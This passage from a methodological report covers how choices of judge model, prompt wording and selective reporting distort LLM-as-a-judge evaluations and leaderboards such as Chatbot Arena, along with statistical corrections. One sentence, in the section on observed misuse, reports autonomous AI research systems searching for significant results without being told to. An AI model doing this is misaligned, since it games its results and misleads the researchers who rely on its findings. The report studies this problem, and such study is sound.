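Z_k = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · E_k

The shared part W raises or lowers every attempt equally, so choosing among attempts gains nothing from it. The expected gain falls to σ · √(1 − ρ) · m_K. For 27 attempts, that is 1.4 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.6 at a correlation of 0.9. The benchmark's selection of prompts is one such shared part, because if it happens to suit the candidate, it does so in every attempt. In the two examples above, σ came from repeated scores on the same answers, so it already leaves out the shared part.

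### Searching for a false result in social-science data

The largest study to search deliberately for wrong conclusions examined text labelling rather than judging. Social scientists use language models to label texts such as tweets or party manifestos, then test hypotheses on the labels. The study introduced the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model or prompt. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and 199 prompts (five to seven per task), producing 13 million labels.

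The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one human labels supported at the 5% significance level.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, cites the study's findings that about 31% of conclusions were wrong under ordinary choices of model and prompt, and that a deliberate search could reverse the direction of 68% of the significant effects.

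The 31% error rate is for the strongest models, and the smallest ones reached 50%. The 31% is the average of two error rates. With GPT-4o, 26% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels came out significant, and 36% of those with a significant effect came out wrong (32% non-significant and 4% significant in the wrong direction).

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two estimates may be almost the same. When the researchers compared the estimates directly, they found a significant difference in 61% of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions. In the rest, the p-value may have just shifted slightly across the 5% threshold.

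The 68% figure depends heavily on letting the researcher use weak models. The table shows how often at least one combination of model and prompt gave the wrong result the researcher wanted.

| What the researcher may report | Invent an effect | Hide an effect | Reverse an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 18 models, any prompt | 94.4% | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| Any of the seven strongest models, any prompt | 69.7% | 68.1% | 19.9% |
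| Only a result that two of those seven share on the same prompt | 61.1% | 62.1% | 14.5% |

A reviewer who accepted labels only from the seven strongest models would block most of the reversals. But a researcher could still easily invent an effect, even if the reviewer also asked for agreement from a second strong model. This fits the previous section's evidence that a second judge often repeats the first one's mistake.

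#### What carries over to judging AI systems

None of these tasks involved evaluating an AI system for a leaderboard, so the percentages do not apply to that setting. The models are also older (the strongest is GPT-4o), and their answers were limited to 20 tokens, which was too short for any reasoning.

The structure carries over best to pass-or-fail grading. Comparing the harmful-response rates of two chatbots is the same kind of test as comparing two parties' manifestos, with the chatbot's name in place of the party's. Suppose the judge flags a share a of harmless replies and misses a share b of harmful ones. If these error rates are the same for both chatbots, then

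reported difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

Such errors shrink the difference, but they can reverse it only by chance unless a and b add up to more than one. A reversal normally requires the judge to have different error rates for the two systems. For example, suppose 10% of chatbot A's replies and 12% of chatbot B's are harmful, and the judge catches all of them. If it also flags 5% of A's harmless replies but only 1% of B's, the reported rates are 14.5% for A and 12.9% for B, and the safer chatbot looks worse. Someone who wanted to favour one system would therefore look for a judge or prompt that flags that system's style of reply less readily.

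Head-to-head comparisons differ more from the labelling tasks, since the judge sees both answers together and there may be no significance test. In both settings, though, researchers can create a new measuring instrument in minutes, at almost no cost, by writing a new prompt. Wrong conclusions in the labelling study were also most common near the significance threshold, which matches the finding that protocol changes matter most for closely matched systems.

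#### A search where the right answer was "no effect"

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, avoided the problem of uncertain human labels by choosing two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so any substantial share of "AI" labels is false. In the other, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody received any treatment between the two days, so the models should pick the second day about half the time.

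The 11 configurations tested varied in their instructions, examples, sampling settings and number of items per request. Some instructions deliberately pushed the model towards the desired answer. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-generated, or put the second day lower in at least 53% of diaries.

The second threshold is too easy to reach. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and a significant result would require 59%, so some of the successes are probably luck. In a preregistered test on the next model released, only one of seven successful configurations still worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose preregistering studies for models that do not exist yet. A search seems to find quirks of one model more often than instructions that mislead models in general.

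### Best-of-27 on Chatbot Arena data

Messing applied the best-of-K calculation to leaderboard scores to estimate how many Elo points a developer would gain by submitting 27 variants and publishing only the best score, if the differences between the scores were all noise. The estimates use 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena.

| Who judges the matches | Gain from the best of 27 | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
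|---|---|---|
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| Several judge models with several prompts, averaged | 32 | 7 |

Averaging over only prompts or only judges gave a gain of 46, so most of the benefit came from averaging over both. A 56-point Elo lead over an equally good opponent corresponds to winning 58% of matches, and a 10-point lead to 51.4%.

The second column of gains matters more for a large leaderboard. With human voters, the gain falls by a factor of 4.5, as expected from averaging out noise over about 20 times as many votes. With one judge and one prompt, it falls only from 56 to 41. Dividing these gains by the multiplier of 2.0 gives standard deviations of 28 and 20.5 points, which fits two sources of variation of about 20 points each (20² + 20² ≈ 28²). More matches nearly eliminate one source but don't reduce the other, which comes from the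 choice of judge and prompt.

The projections rest on a statistical model that divides the noise among its sources, and they describe potential gains rather than observed ones. How much of the fixed part developers can exploit also depends on the leaderboard's rules. If developers can choose the judge or prompt for each attempt, they can exploit all of it. If the leaderboard sets both, a judge's general harshness or leniency affects every variant alike, so developers gain only from quirks that favour one variant over another.

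An earlier version of Messing's paper made the same calculation for ratings. Reporting the best of 10 variants added 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.06 on a safety score from 0 to 1. The safety increase equals six percentage points, on a benchmark where 94% of responses were already safe.

### The private variants before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how AI companies used Chatbot Arena, where human visitors judge the models. The site let companies enter unreleased models anonymously, collect votes on them and leave most of them unpublished. In about 5,800 comparisons collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 and the start-up Reka had one. Including the site's separate image leaderboard, Meta had 43. They found no private models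 from academic laboratories.

They argued that this allowed a best-of-K strategy and simulated the gain from it. Their text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but their summary of findings gives about 100 points for only 10. These figures can't both describe the same simulation. By the formula above, the first implies a standard deviation of 27 points among the variants, and the second implies 65 points.

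In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Chatbot Arena's operator, LMArena, disputed the estimate. It objected that the simulated gain was arbitrary because it depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. LMArena's own analysis put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's lower figure if the variants are equally good. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of an Elo score is about 347/√n after n votes, or about 6 points after 3,000 votes. Messing projects a similar gain for human voters, 10 points from 27 variants.

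#### Real differences between variants

Meta's variants were probably not equally good, however, and this changes what a large gain means. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of τ and the noise one of σ. The best observed score then exceeds the average by m_K · √(τ² + σ²), and the part of that gain which is only luck is

m_K · σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With 20 variants, a τ of 27 points and a σ of 5, the expected gain is 51 points, of which measurement error accounts for less than 2. A developer can therefore gain about 50 points even with thousands of votes, but mostly by finding a variant that voters really do prefer. LMArena similarly argued that any sizeable boost must come from a better model.

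Choosing the best of many variants can still make the comparison with other companies unfair. Singh and colleagues also simulated two families of models in which the weaker family could test many variants and the stronger one could submit only one. The weaker family could score higher because its best variant competed against a typical variant from its rival. The best variant is also only the one that most pleases Chatbot Arena's visitors, which may not help with other tasks.

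LMArena replied that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. LMArena was defending its own leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues disclose that Cohere employs several members of their team and had entered its own models there. Four of Cohere's private variants were part of the research.

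#### Submitting the same model twice

Singh and colleagues also tested the strategy on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling the operator, LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the gap was statistical noise because the confidence intervals overlapped.

Both descriptions are correct, since a developer who submits a model twice is exploiting noise. The intervals of roughly ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11 for each copy, so two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Publishing the better of two copies would gain about 6 points over the average.

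They then entered two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. This gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked.

#### What happens after release

The score inflation from choosing a lucky variant shrinks as the model collects more votes, because the new votes play no part in the choice. If the developer chose the variant after 3,000 votes and another 3,000 arrive, about half the inflation remains. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after release.

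A judge benchmark with a fixed set of prompts has no such correction. If a researcher reports the best of 27 protocols on Arena-Hard, rerunning that protocol removes only the part of its advantage that came from random variation between runs. Most of the advantage remains, because the researcher chose the protocol for how it scores those particular answers.

### Possible and observed misuse

The calculations and searches above show that selective choice could greatly distort results. There is much less evidence that people do choose selectively, and most of it comes from outside judge evaluations.

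The private testing itself is well documented. LMArena did not dispute the number of Meta's variants, and the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still counts 27 in its abstract, though it attributes them only to "one provider". LMArena also confirmed that it publishes results only for publicly available models, so the scores of discarded variants stayed private.

But Singh and colleagues could not see those scores, so they could not check whether Meta released the highest-scoring variant or how much that choice raised its rank. Companies also have ordinary reasons to test several versions before a release. The case establishes that a company could have selected on the score and that readers could not see the attempts it left out, but not how much, if at all, this distorted the result.

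Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated on the leaderboard's scores, which gives companies an incentive to report selectively. Reiter (2025) describes another alleged case, involving SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Alejandro Cuadron had reported a much lower score for OpenAI's o1 than the company had published. Reiter concluded that OpenAI had altered the benchmark in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless. His account is second-hand and the result is disputed. The dispute was also about how the test was run, not about selection from many unpublished scores.

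In other fields, the clearest proof has come from formal investigations. Thomas and colleagues describe Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, which repeatedly reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared and had eighteen papers retracted. Thomas and colleagues also cite two studies in which autonomous AI research systems searched for significant results without being told to. This matters for judge evaluations because an agent can try hundreds of prompts overnight.

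Nobody appears to have documented a comparable case of hidden selection in a judge evaluation. In the nearest example among the studies discussed so far, Han and Kim dropped a planned judge after seeing some of their results, but they disclosed it. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that selection is rare, because a paper that reports the best of 20 prompts looks the same as one that tried a single prompt. A researcher may not even think of the other 19 as attempts. Rewriting a judge prompt until its verdicts "look right" is a normal part of building an evaluation, but it can have the same effect as a deliberate search if the researcher hopes a particular system will win.

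## Measuring and reducing the uncertainty that protocol choices add

An ordinary confidence interval reflects only how much the verdicts vary from item to item, so it does not account for the choice of protocol. An item is one question with the answer or answers to be judged.

### What an ordinary interval estimates

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that the same score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, so its only uncertainty comes from variation between reruns. Generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, so its interval must also account for the choice of questions. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its summary of this work, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly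 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

A judge evaluation has a third possible target, the average score over all the judges and prompts that a careful researcher might have used. An interval for either of the other two quantities is too narrow for this one, and adding items makes the mismatch worse. Let s be the standard error from the choice of items and c the standard deviation of scores across protocols. If both kinds of error are normal, a nominal 95% interval from one protocol contains the average over protocols with probability

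coverage = 2Φ(1.96 · s / √(s² + c²)) − 1

Adding items shrinks s but does not change c. The table assumes, for illustration, that c is 2 points and that the candidate wins about half its comparisons, with no ties.

| Items | Reported interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 points | 93% |
| 500 | ± 4.4 points | 86% |
| 2,000 | ± 2.2 points | 66% |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 points | 37% |

Messing found the same pattern in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three judges scored 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches with five versions of the judge prompt, and the target was the average of all 15 judge-prompt combinations. Intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they covered the target only 78% of the time. By the formula above, 78% coverage means that the standard deviation across protocols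 was about 1.25 times the standard error from sampling matches. Because the target is the average of these same combinations, coverage does not measure whether they agree with people.

### Dividing the variance among its sources

Messing calls his alternative "total evaluation error". It adapts generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to work out how many raters and test questions a study needs. In a pilot study, every judge grades the same items with every version of the judge prompt (called a wording below), and a statistical model estimates how much each source contributes to the variance. In simplified form, the average over N items, M judges and V wordings has variance

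σ²_I/N + σ²_J/M + σ²_W/V + σ²_IJ/(NM) + σ²_IW/(NV) + σ²_JW/(MV) + σ²_E/(NMV)

The first three terms are for items (I), judges (J) and wordings (W). The next three are interactions. For instance, the item-judge term is large if particular judges are harsh on particular items. The last term covers rerun noise and everything else. Messing's full version also includes temperature and has a separate term for reruns.

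The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. They describe a harmful-response rate of about 30%, in percentage points.

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance: 500 items, 1 judge, 1 wording | Variance: 5,000 items, 1 judge, 1 wording | Variance: 500 items, 3 judges, 3 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 40 | 3.20 | 0.32 | 3.20 |
| Judge | 3 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| Wording | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
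| Item × judge | 15 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Item × wording | 10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Judge × wording | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.44 |
| Remainder | 15 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 21.30 | 17.43 | 8.24 |
| Standard error | | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

Using ten times as many items barely reduces the standard error, because 17 of the 21.3 units of variance do not depend on N. Using three judges and three wordings reduces it to 2.9 points, with slightly fewer calls than that. An ordinary interval would make the larger single-judge study look more accurate, because its standard error includes only the rows that involve items or the remainder. That standard error would fall from 2.1 points to 0.7 in the larger single-judge study, even though the study with three judges and three wordings is more accurate.

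The judge variance is the weak point, because a standard deviation estimated from three judges is very imprecise. If judges' averages are roughly normal, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The formula also treats the three judges as a sample from a wider pool, which makes the interval for the average too wide for a reader who cares only about those three. In Messing's simulations, such intervals contained a fixed panel's average 99% to 100% of the time.

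### What dominates on a safety benchmark

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models answered 36 demonstration prompts, which gave 141 usable responses. Three judges graded each response with five wordings and eight repetitions. About 94% of the responses were safe.

The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the main effect of wording for less than 0.5%. With any one judge left out, the three terms that involve judges still made up 68% to 83% of the variance. In this application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

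Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much as the single-judge design and reduced the error by only about another 5%. Grading fewer items with more judges could cut the error by 9% at no extra cost. These results describe a hypothetical panel, because AILuminate replaced its original judges with one specially trained evaluator in version 1.2.

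### Why wording looks negligible here but not on HarmBench

Messing's wording share is below 0.5%, yet changing the wording in Zhang's HarmBench experiment moved one model's harmful rate by 24.2 points. Most of this apparent conflict comes from how Messing calculates the shares, which describe the variance that remains after averaging over three judges and five wordings. Averaging divides the judge term by 3 but the judge-wording term by 15, so the published shares make the judge-wording term look much smaller than it is in a study with one judge and one wording. Multiplying each share by its divisor recovers the relative sizes for such a study.

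| Source | Share after averaging | Relative size with one judge and one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | 131 |
| Judge × wording | 12.4% | 186 |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | 50 |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% | 21 |
| Wording | under 0.5% | under 3 |

This reading also reproduces the 49% reduction in the standard error, which suggests that the reading is right. Wording therefore mattered a lot on AILuminate, but a wording that made one judge stricter did not tend to make the others stricter. Zhang used only one judge in the main experiment, so the 24-point swing includes both the general effect of each wording and its particular effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

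The two results are also in different units. The 24.2 points are the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 results for the most affected of six models, whereas a share of variance isn't measured in points. Messing's analysis pools the responses of four models, so the closest counterpart in Zhang's data is the harmful rate averaged over all six models, which has a standard deviation of 4.3 points across the 12 wordings.

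The benchmarks' items probably explain some of the remaining difference, because a new wording can change only disputable verdicts. Few of AILuminate's responses were borderline, whereas HarmBench's copyright requests produced many disputable ones.

### Which wordings belong in the average

Every variance share also depends on which wordings the researcher includes. Messing requires the wordings to measure the same thing, with the same task or rubric, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Zhang's switch from claim-by-claim to overall assessment might not meet that requirement, although the rewordings within each condition probably would.

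Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, shows how much the rule matters. MMLU has an answer key and needs no judge, so the wordings are instructions to the model taking the test. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the terms involving wording made up a total of 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded it because it broke the answer-format rule. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off responses wrong, these terms' share of the variance would have risen to 70%.

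The exclusion is reasonable for measuring knowledge, since a cut-off response reveals little about what a model knows. But a study of how much published scores vary in practice should include the fifth prompt, because a developer might well write it by accident. The same question arises on HarmBench, with no obvious answer. Leaving out Zhang's third wordings, which were consistently the strictest, lowers DeepSeek V3's average harmful rate from 26.2% to 21.5% and cuts the variance across wordings by almost half, yet nothing in the text of those prompts clearly disqualifies them. The width of an interval that allows for protocol choice therefore depends on which protocols the researcher considers acceptable.

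### Why averaging cannot remove a shared bias

Averaging works well for reducing the effect of quirks that differ between judges. On the Chatbot Arena matches, averaging ratings over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. For head-to-head verdicts, agreement rose less, from 68.3% to 69.6%. Averaging also reduces the protocol noise that a researcher could exploit by choosing protocols selectively.

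Averaging across judges does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose three judges overstate a candidate's lead by 3, 4 and 5 points because they all overrate long answers. Their average is 4 points too high. The variance formula estimates judge error from the differences between judges, which here have a standard deviation of only 1 point, so the judge term contributes a standard error of about 0.6 points. Adding more judges with the same bias would reduce that standard error further. The interval would narrow, as it did when one judge graded more items, but its center would still be 4 points too high.

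In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) averaged the scores that six judges from six providers gave to 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. The averaged scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but scores from trained human raters did not (p = 0.47). The judges had rated essays about being busy 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. Comparing four AI systems instead of four topics would raise the same statistical problem, since a panel of judges can share a preference for one system's style.

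Checking the panel's agreement with human raters would not have exposed the problem. On a random sample of the essays, the weighted kappa between the panel and human raters was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures. This is probably because noise in a judge's ratings masks its bias, while with a precise judge even a small bias produces a statistically significant result. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement did reduce false positives, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81 when bias was strong.

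### Correcting a score with human labels

Detecting a shared bias requires information from outside the panel, usually human labels on a random sample of items. The oldest correction is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful replies it flags) and q₀ its specificity (the share of harmless replies it passes). If the true harmful rate is θ, the judge reports

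p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 24% of all replies, and human labels show it catches 80% of harmful replies and passes 90% of harmless ones. The corrected rate of harmful replies is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.14/0.70, or 20%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J magnifies errors. A one-point error in the flagged rate becomes about 1.4 points when J is 0.7 and five points when J is 0.2.

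Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids this division. It measures how far the judge is off on the labelled items and subtracts that amount from the judge's overall score. If the judge flags 25% of the labelled replies and people flag 21%, the judge is four points too high, so its 24% on the unlabelled replies becomes 20%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

θ = human rate on labelled items + λ · (judge's rate on unlabelled items − judge's rate on labelled items)

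With λ = 1, this gives 21 + (24 − 25) = 20%, the same as ordinary PPI. With λ = 0, the judge has no effect and the result is 21%. The method uses the λ that minimises the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in simulations and on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The votes compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and 10% of the votes served as human labels. The table shows results from 1,000 random splits for intervals that should contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

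| Method | Coverage | Width of interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not a valid interval |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 27–30 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals are so wide that they are almost useless. For comparison, an interval from 5% to 95% is 90 points wide. Chen and colleagues also prove that ordinary PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance.

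Even the PPI++ intervals are wide, and the judges did very little to narrow them. By the standard approximation, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide. The judges' estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts correlated only weakly with the votes. The correction made the scores valid, but these judges could not replace additional human votes.

Arawjo gives a formula for deciding in advance whether a judge will help. If people label n of N items and the squared correlation between judge and human scores is ρ², the combined data are worth about

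n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels. With 30 labels, 300 items and a ρ² of 0.4, that is 47 labels. He recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge below 0.2, with at least 30 labels per system. The labelled items must be a random sample, and the researcher must not have used them to tune the judge's prompt. Otherwise, the judge will look better on those items than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

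With 30 labels per topic, the correction removed the false result in the essay example (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, as a valid test should.

### Using one correction for two systems

Human labels cost money, so a researcher comparing two systems may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and use them for both. With the Rogan-Gladen formula, the corrected difference between the systems is then the raw difference divided by J. This only undoes the shrinkage described in the previous section. As long as J is positive, the same system stays ahead, so the correction cannot reverse a wrong conclusion about which system is better.

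*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
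| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The shared correction divided the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 to get −33, which made a wrong answer much worse while appearing more rigorous. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

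Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values. A large difference rules out applying the same correction to both systems, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead with high confidence when the systems were practically level. Collecting separate labels for each system is safer, especially when the systems perform similarly.

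### When the human labels depend on the question

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but collecting those labels also involves protocol choices. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items where a rater considers more than one answer reasonable. A forced-choice form makes the rater pick one answer, while a "response set" form lets the rater select every answer that could apply.

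Forced-choice and response-set ratings can lead to different decisions about the same item. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic when they must choose, and 30% of those who choose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic" as reasonable. Then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 58%, consider "toxic" a reasonable label. A moderator who removes comments when at least half the raters accept that label would keep this one based on the forced choices but remove it based on the response sets. Judges have their own ways of choosing between reasonable labels, so a judge can match people's forced choices well and still disagree with them about which labels are reasonable.

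Across 11 rating tasks and eight judge models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the form of the human ratings often changed which judge looked best. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh against forced-choice ratings. Against response-set ratings, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

The datasets in these experiments contained only forced choices, so the researchers constructed the human response sets by simulating how often people would accept a second answer, using a range of rates taken from the judge models. The 30% figure therefore shows how large the effect could be if people accept a second answer as often as the models do. When people rarely accept one, the choice of form matters less, provided the researcher compares the full distributions of human and judge ratings instead of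 reducing each item to a majority label.

A clearer rating form can prevent much of the problem. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. For existing forced-choice data, they suggest collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings on a small subset. In their experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with response-set ratings for the full dataset.

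## Preregistration, multiverse analysis and reporting rules

The corrections in the previous section need human labels, but most text-generation papers that use a judge never compare its judgments with people's. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of papers used judges before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, and judges overtook human evaluation, which 43% used.

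### What researchers report

In the study, 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge (37.4%) compared it with human ratings. The headline figure of fewer than 8% is a share of all 3,334 papers, including those that used no judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff mistakenly cite it as a share of the papers with a judge.

Of the 679 papers, 433 also had people rate the outputs, but 179 of those never compared the human ratings with the LLM judge's. About three-quarters of the 179 could have done so, because people and the LLM judge had used at least one criterion in common. If those papers had reported the comparison, the share of all 679 papers reporting it would have been almost 58%. These counts are approximate, because a language model classified the papers and agreed with human readers on 89% of a sample of 90.

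Comparing LLM judges with humans on overall quality alone can also miss problems on narrower criteria. In 70 papers that the researchers read themselves, judges' scores correlated moderately well with human scores for overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers, 23 of which checked the judge against human or reference labels in at least one language. In some of these papers that language was English, where judges need checking least. One paper built a judge for dialogue in five languages but compared its judgments with human ones only in English.

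Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found that 36 of 49 healthcare studies did not test for bias. Only three tested for position bias, which is less concerning because only seven used pairwise comparison. None of the 49 checked whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time, and 13 involved no human evaluators.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published up to 2024. Of these, 17.1% used a judge for at least part of the scoring, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. No one seems to have counted how many papers include the judge's full prompt or the rule for scoring ties.

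Even research on judge reliability can leave out uncertainty intervals. Norman and colleagues report single values, partly on the grounds that they scored every question in each benchmark rather than a sample. That reasoning applies only to those exact questions. They did release every verdict, so other researchers can calculate the intervals.

### Many analysts, one dataset

An undisclosed choice matters more if other careful researchers would have chosen differently. Two large studies gave many teams the same data and questions to test whether their choices would differ.

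In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, which means 31% higher odds of a red card for dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant effect, so they disagreed mainly about the strength of the evidence. The teams had commented on one another's methods before settling their final analyses, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their results.

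In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, and no two teams processed the data in the same way. On one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, compared with 6% on each of three others and 21% to 37% on the remaining five. On average across the nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

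Teams that reached different conclusions had often produced similar maps of brain activity. Their yes-or-no answers differed partly because they set the threshold for significance in different ways. Judge evaluations have the same problem when two protocols give a candidate nearly the same score, such as 49 and 51, but the small difference changes which candidate wins.

Nobody appears to have run a many-analysts study of judge evaluations. In each judge experiment described so far, a single team chose which options to vary, and independent teams might choose a wider or narrower range.

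### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A single team can approximate a many-analysts study by running many analyses itself. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed listing the reasonable options at each step, running every combination and publishing all the results. The paper applied this method to a study that linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political views. Several of the study's findings lost significance under other reasonable ways of classifying the women's fertility and relationship status.

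Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) added a formal test in *Specification Curve Analysis*. The researcher sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, plots them as a curve and shows underneath which options produced each one. They ran 1,728 analyses of the claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, and only 37 gave a significant result. To see what chance would produce, a researcher can shuffle the variable of interest, such as the hurricanes' names, and rerun all the analyses many times. The test compares the real curve with the shuffled ones, which accounts for the tendency of analyses of the same data to agree.

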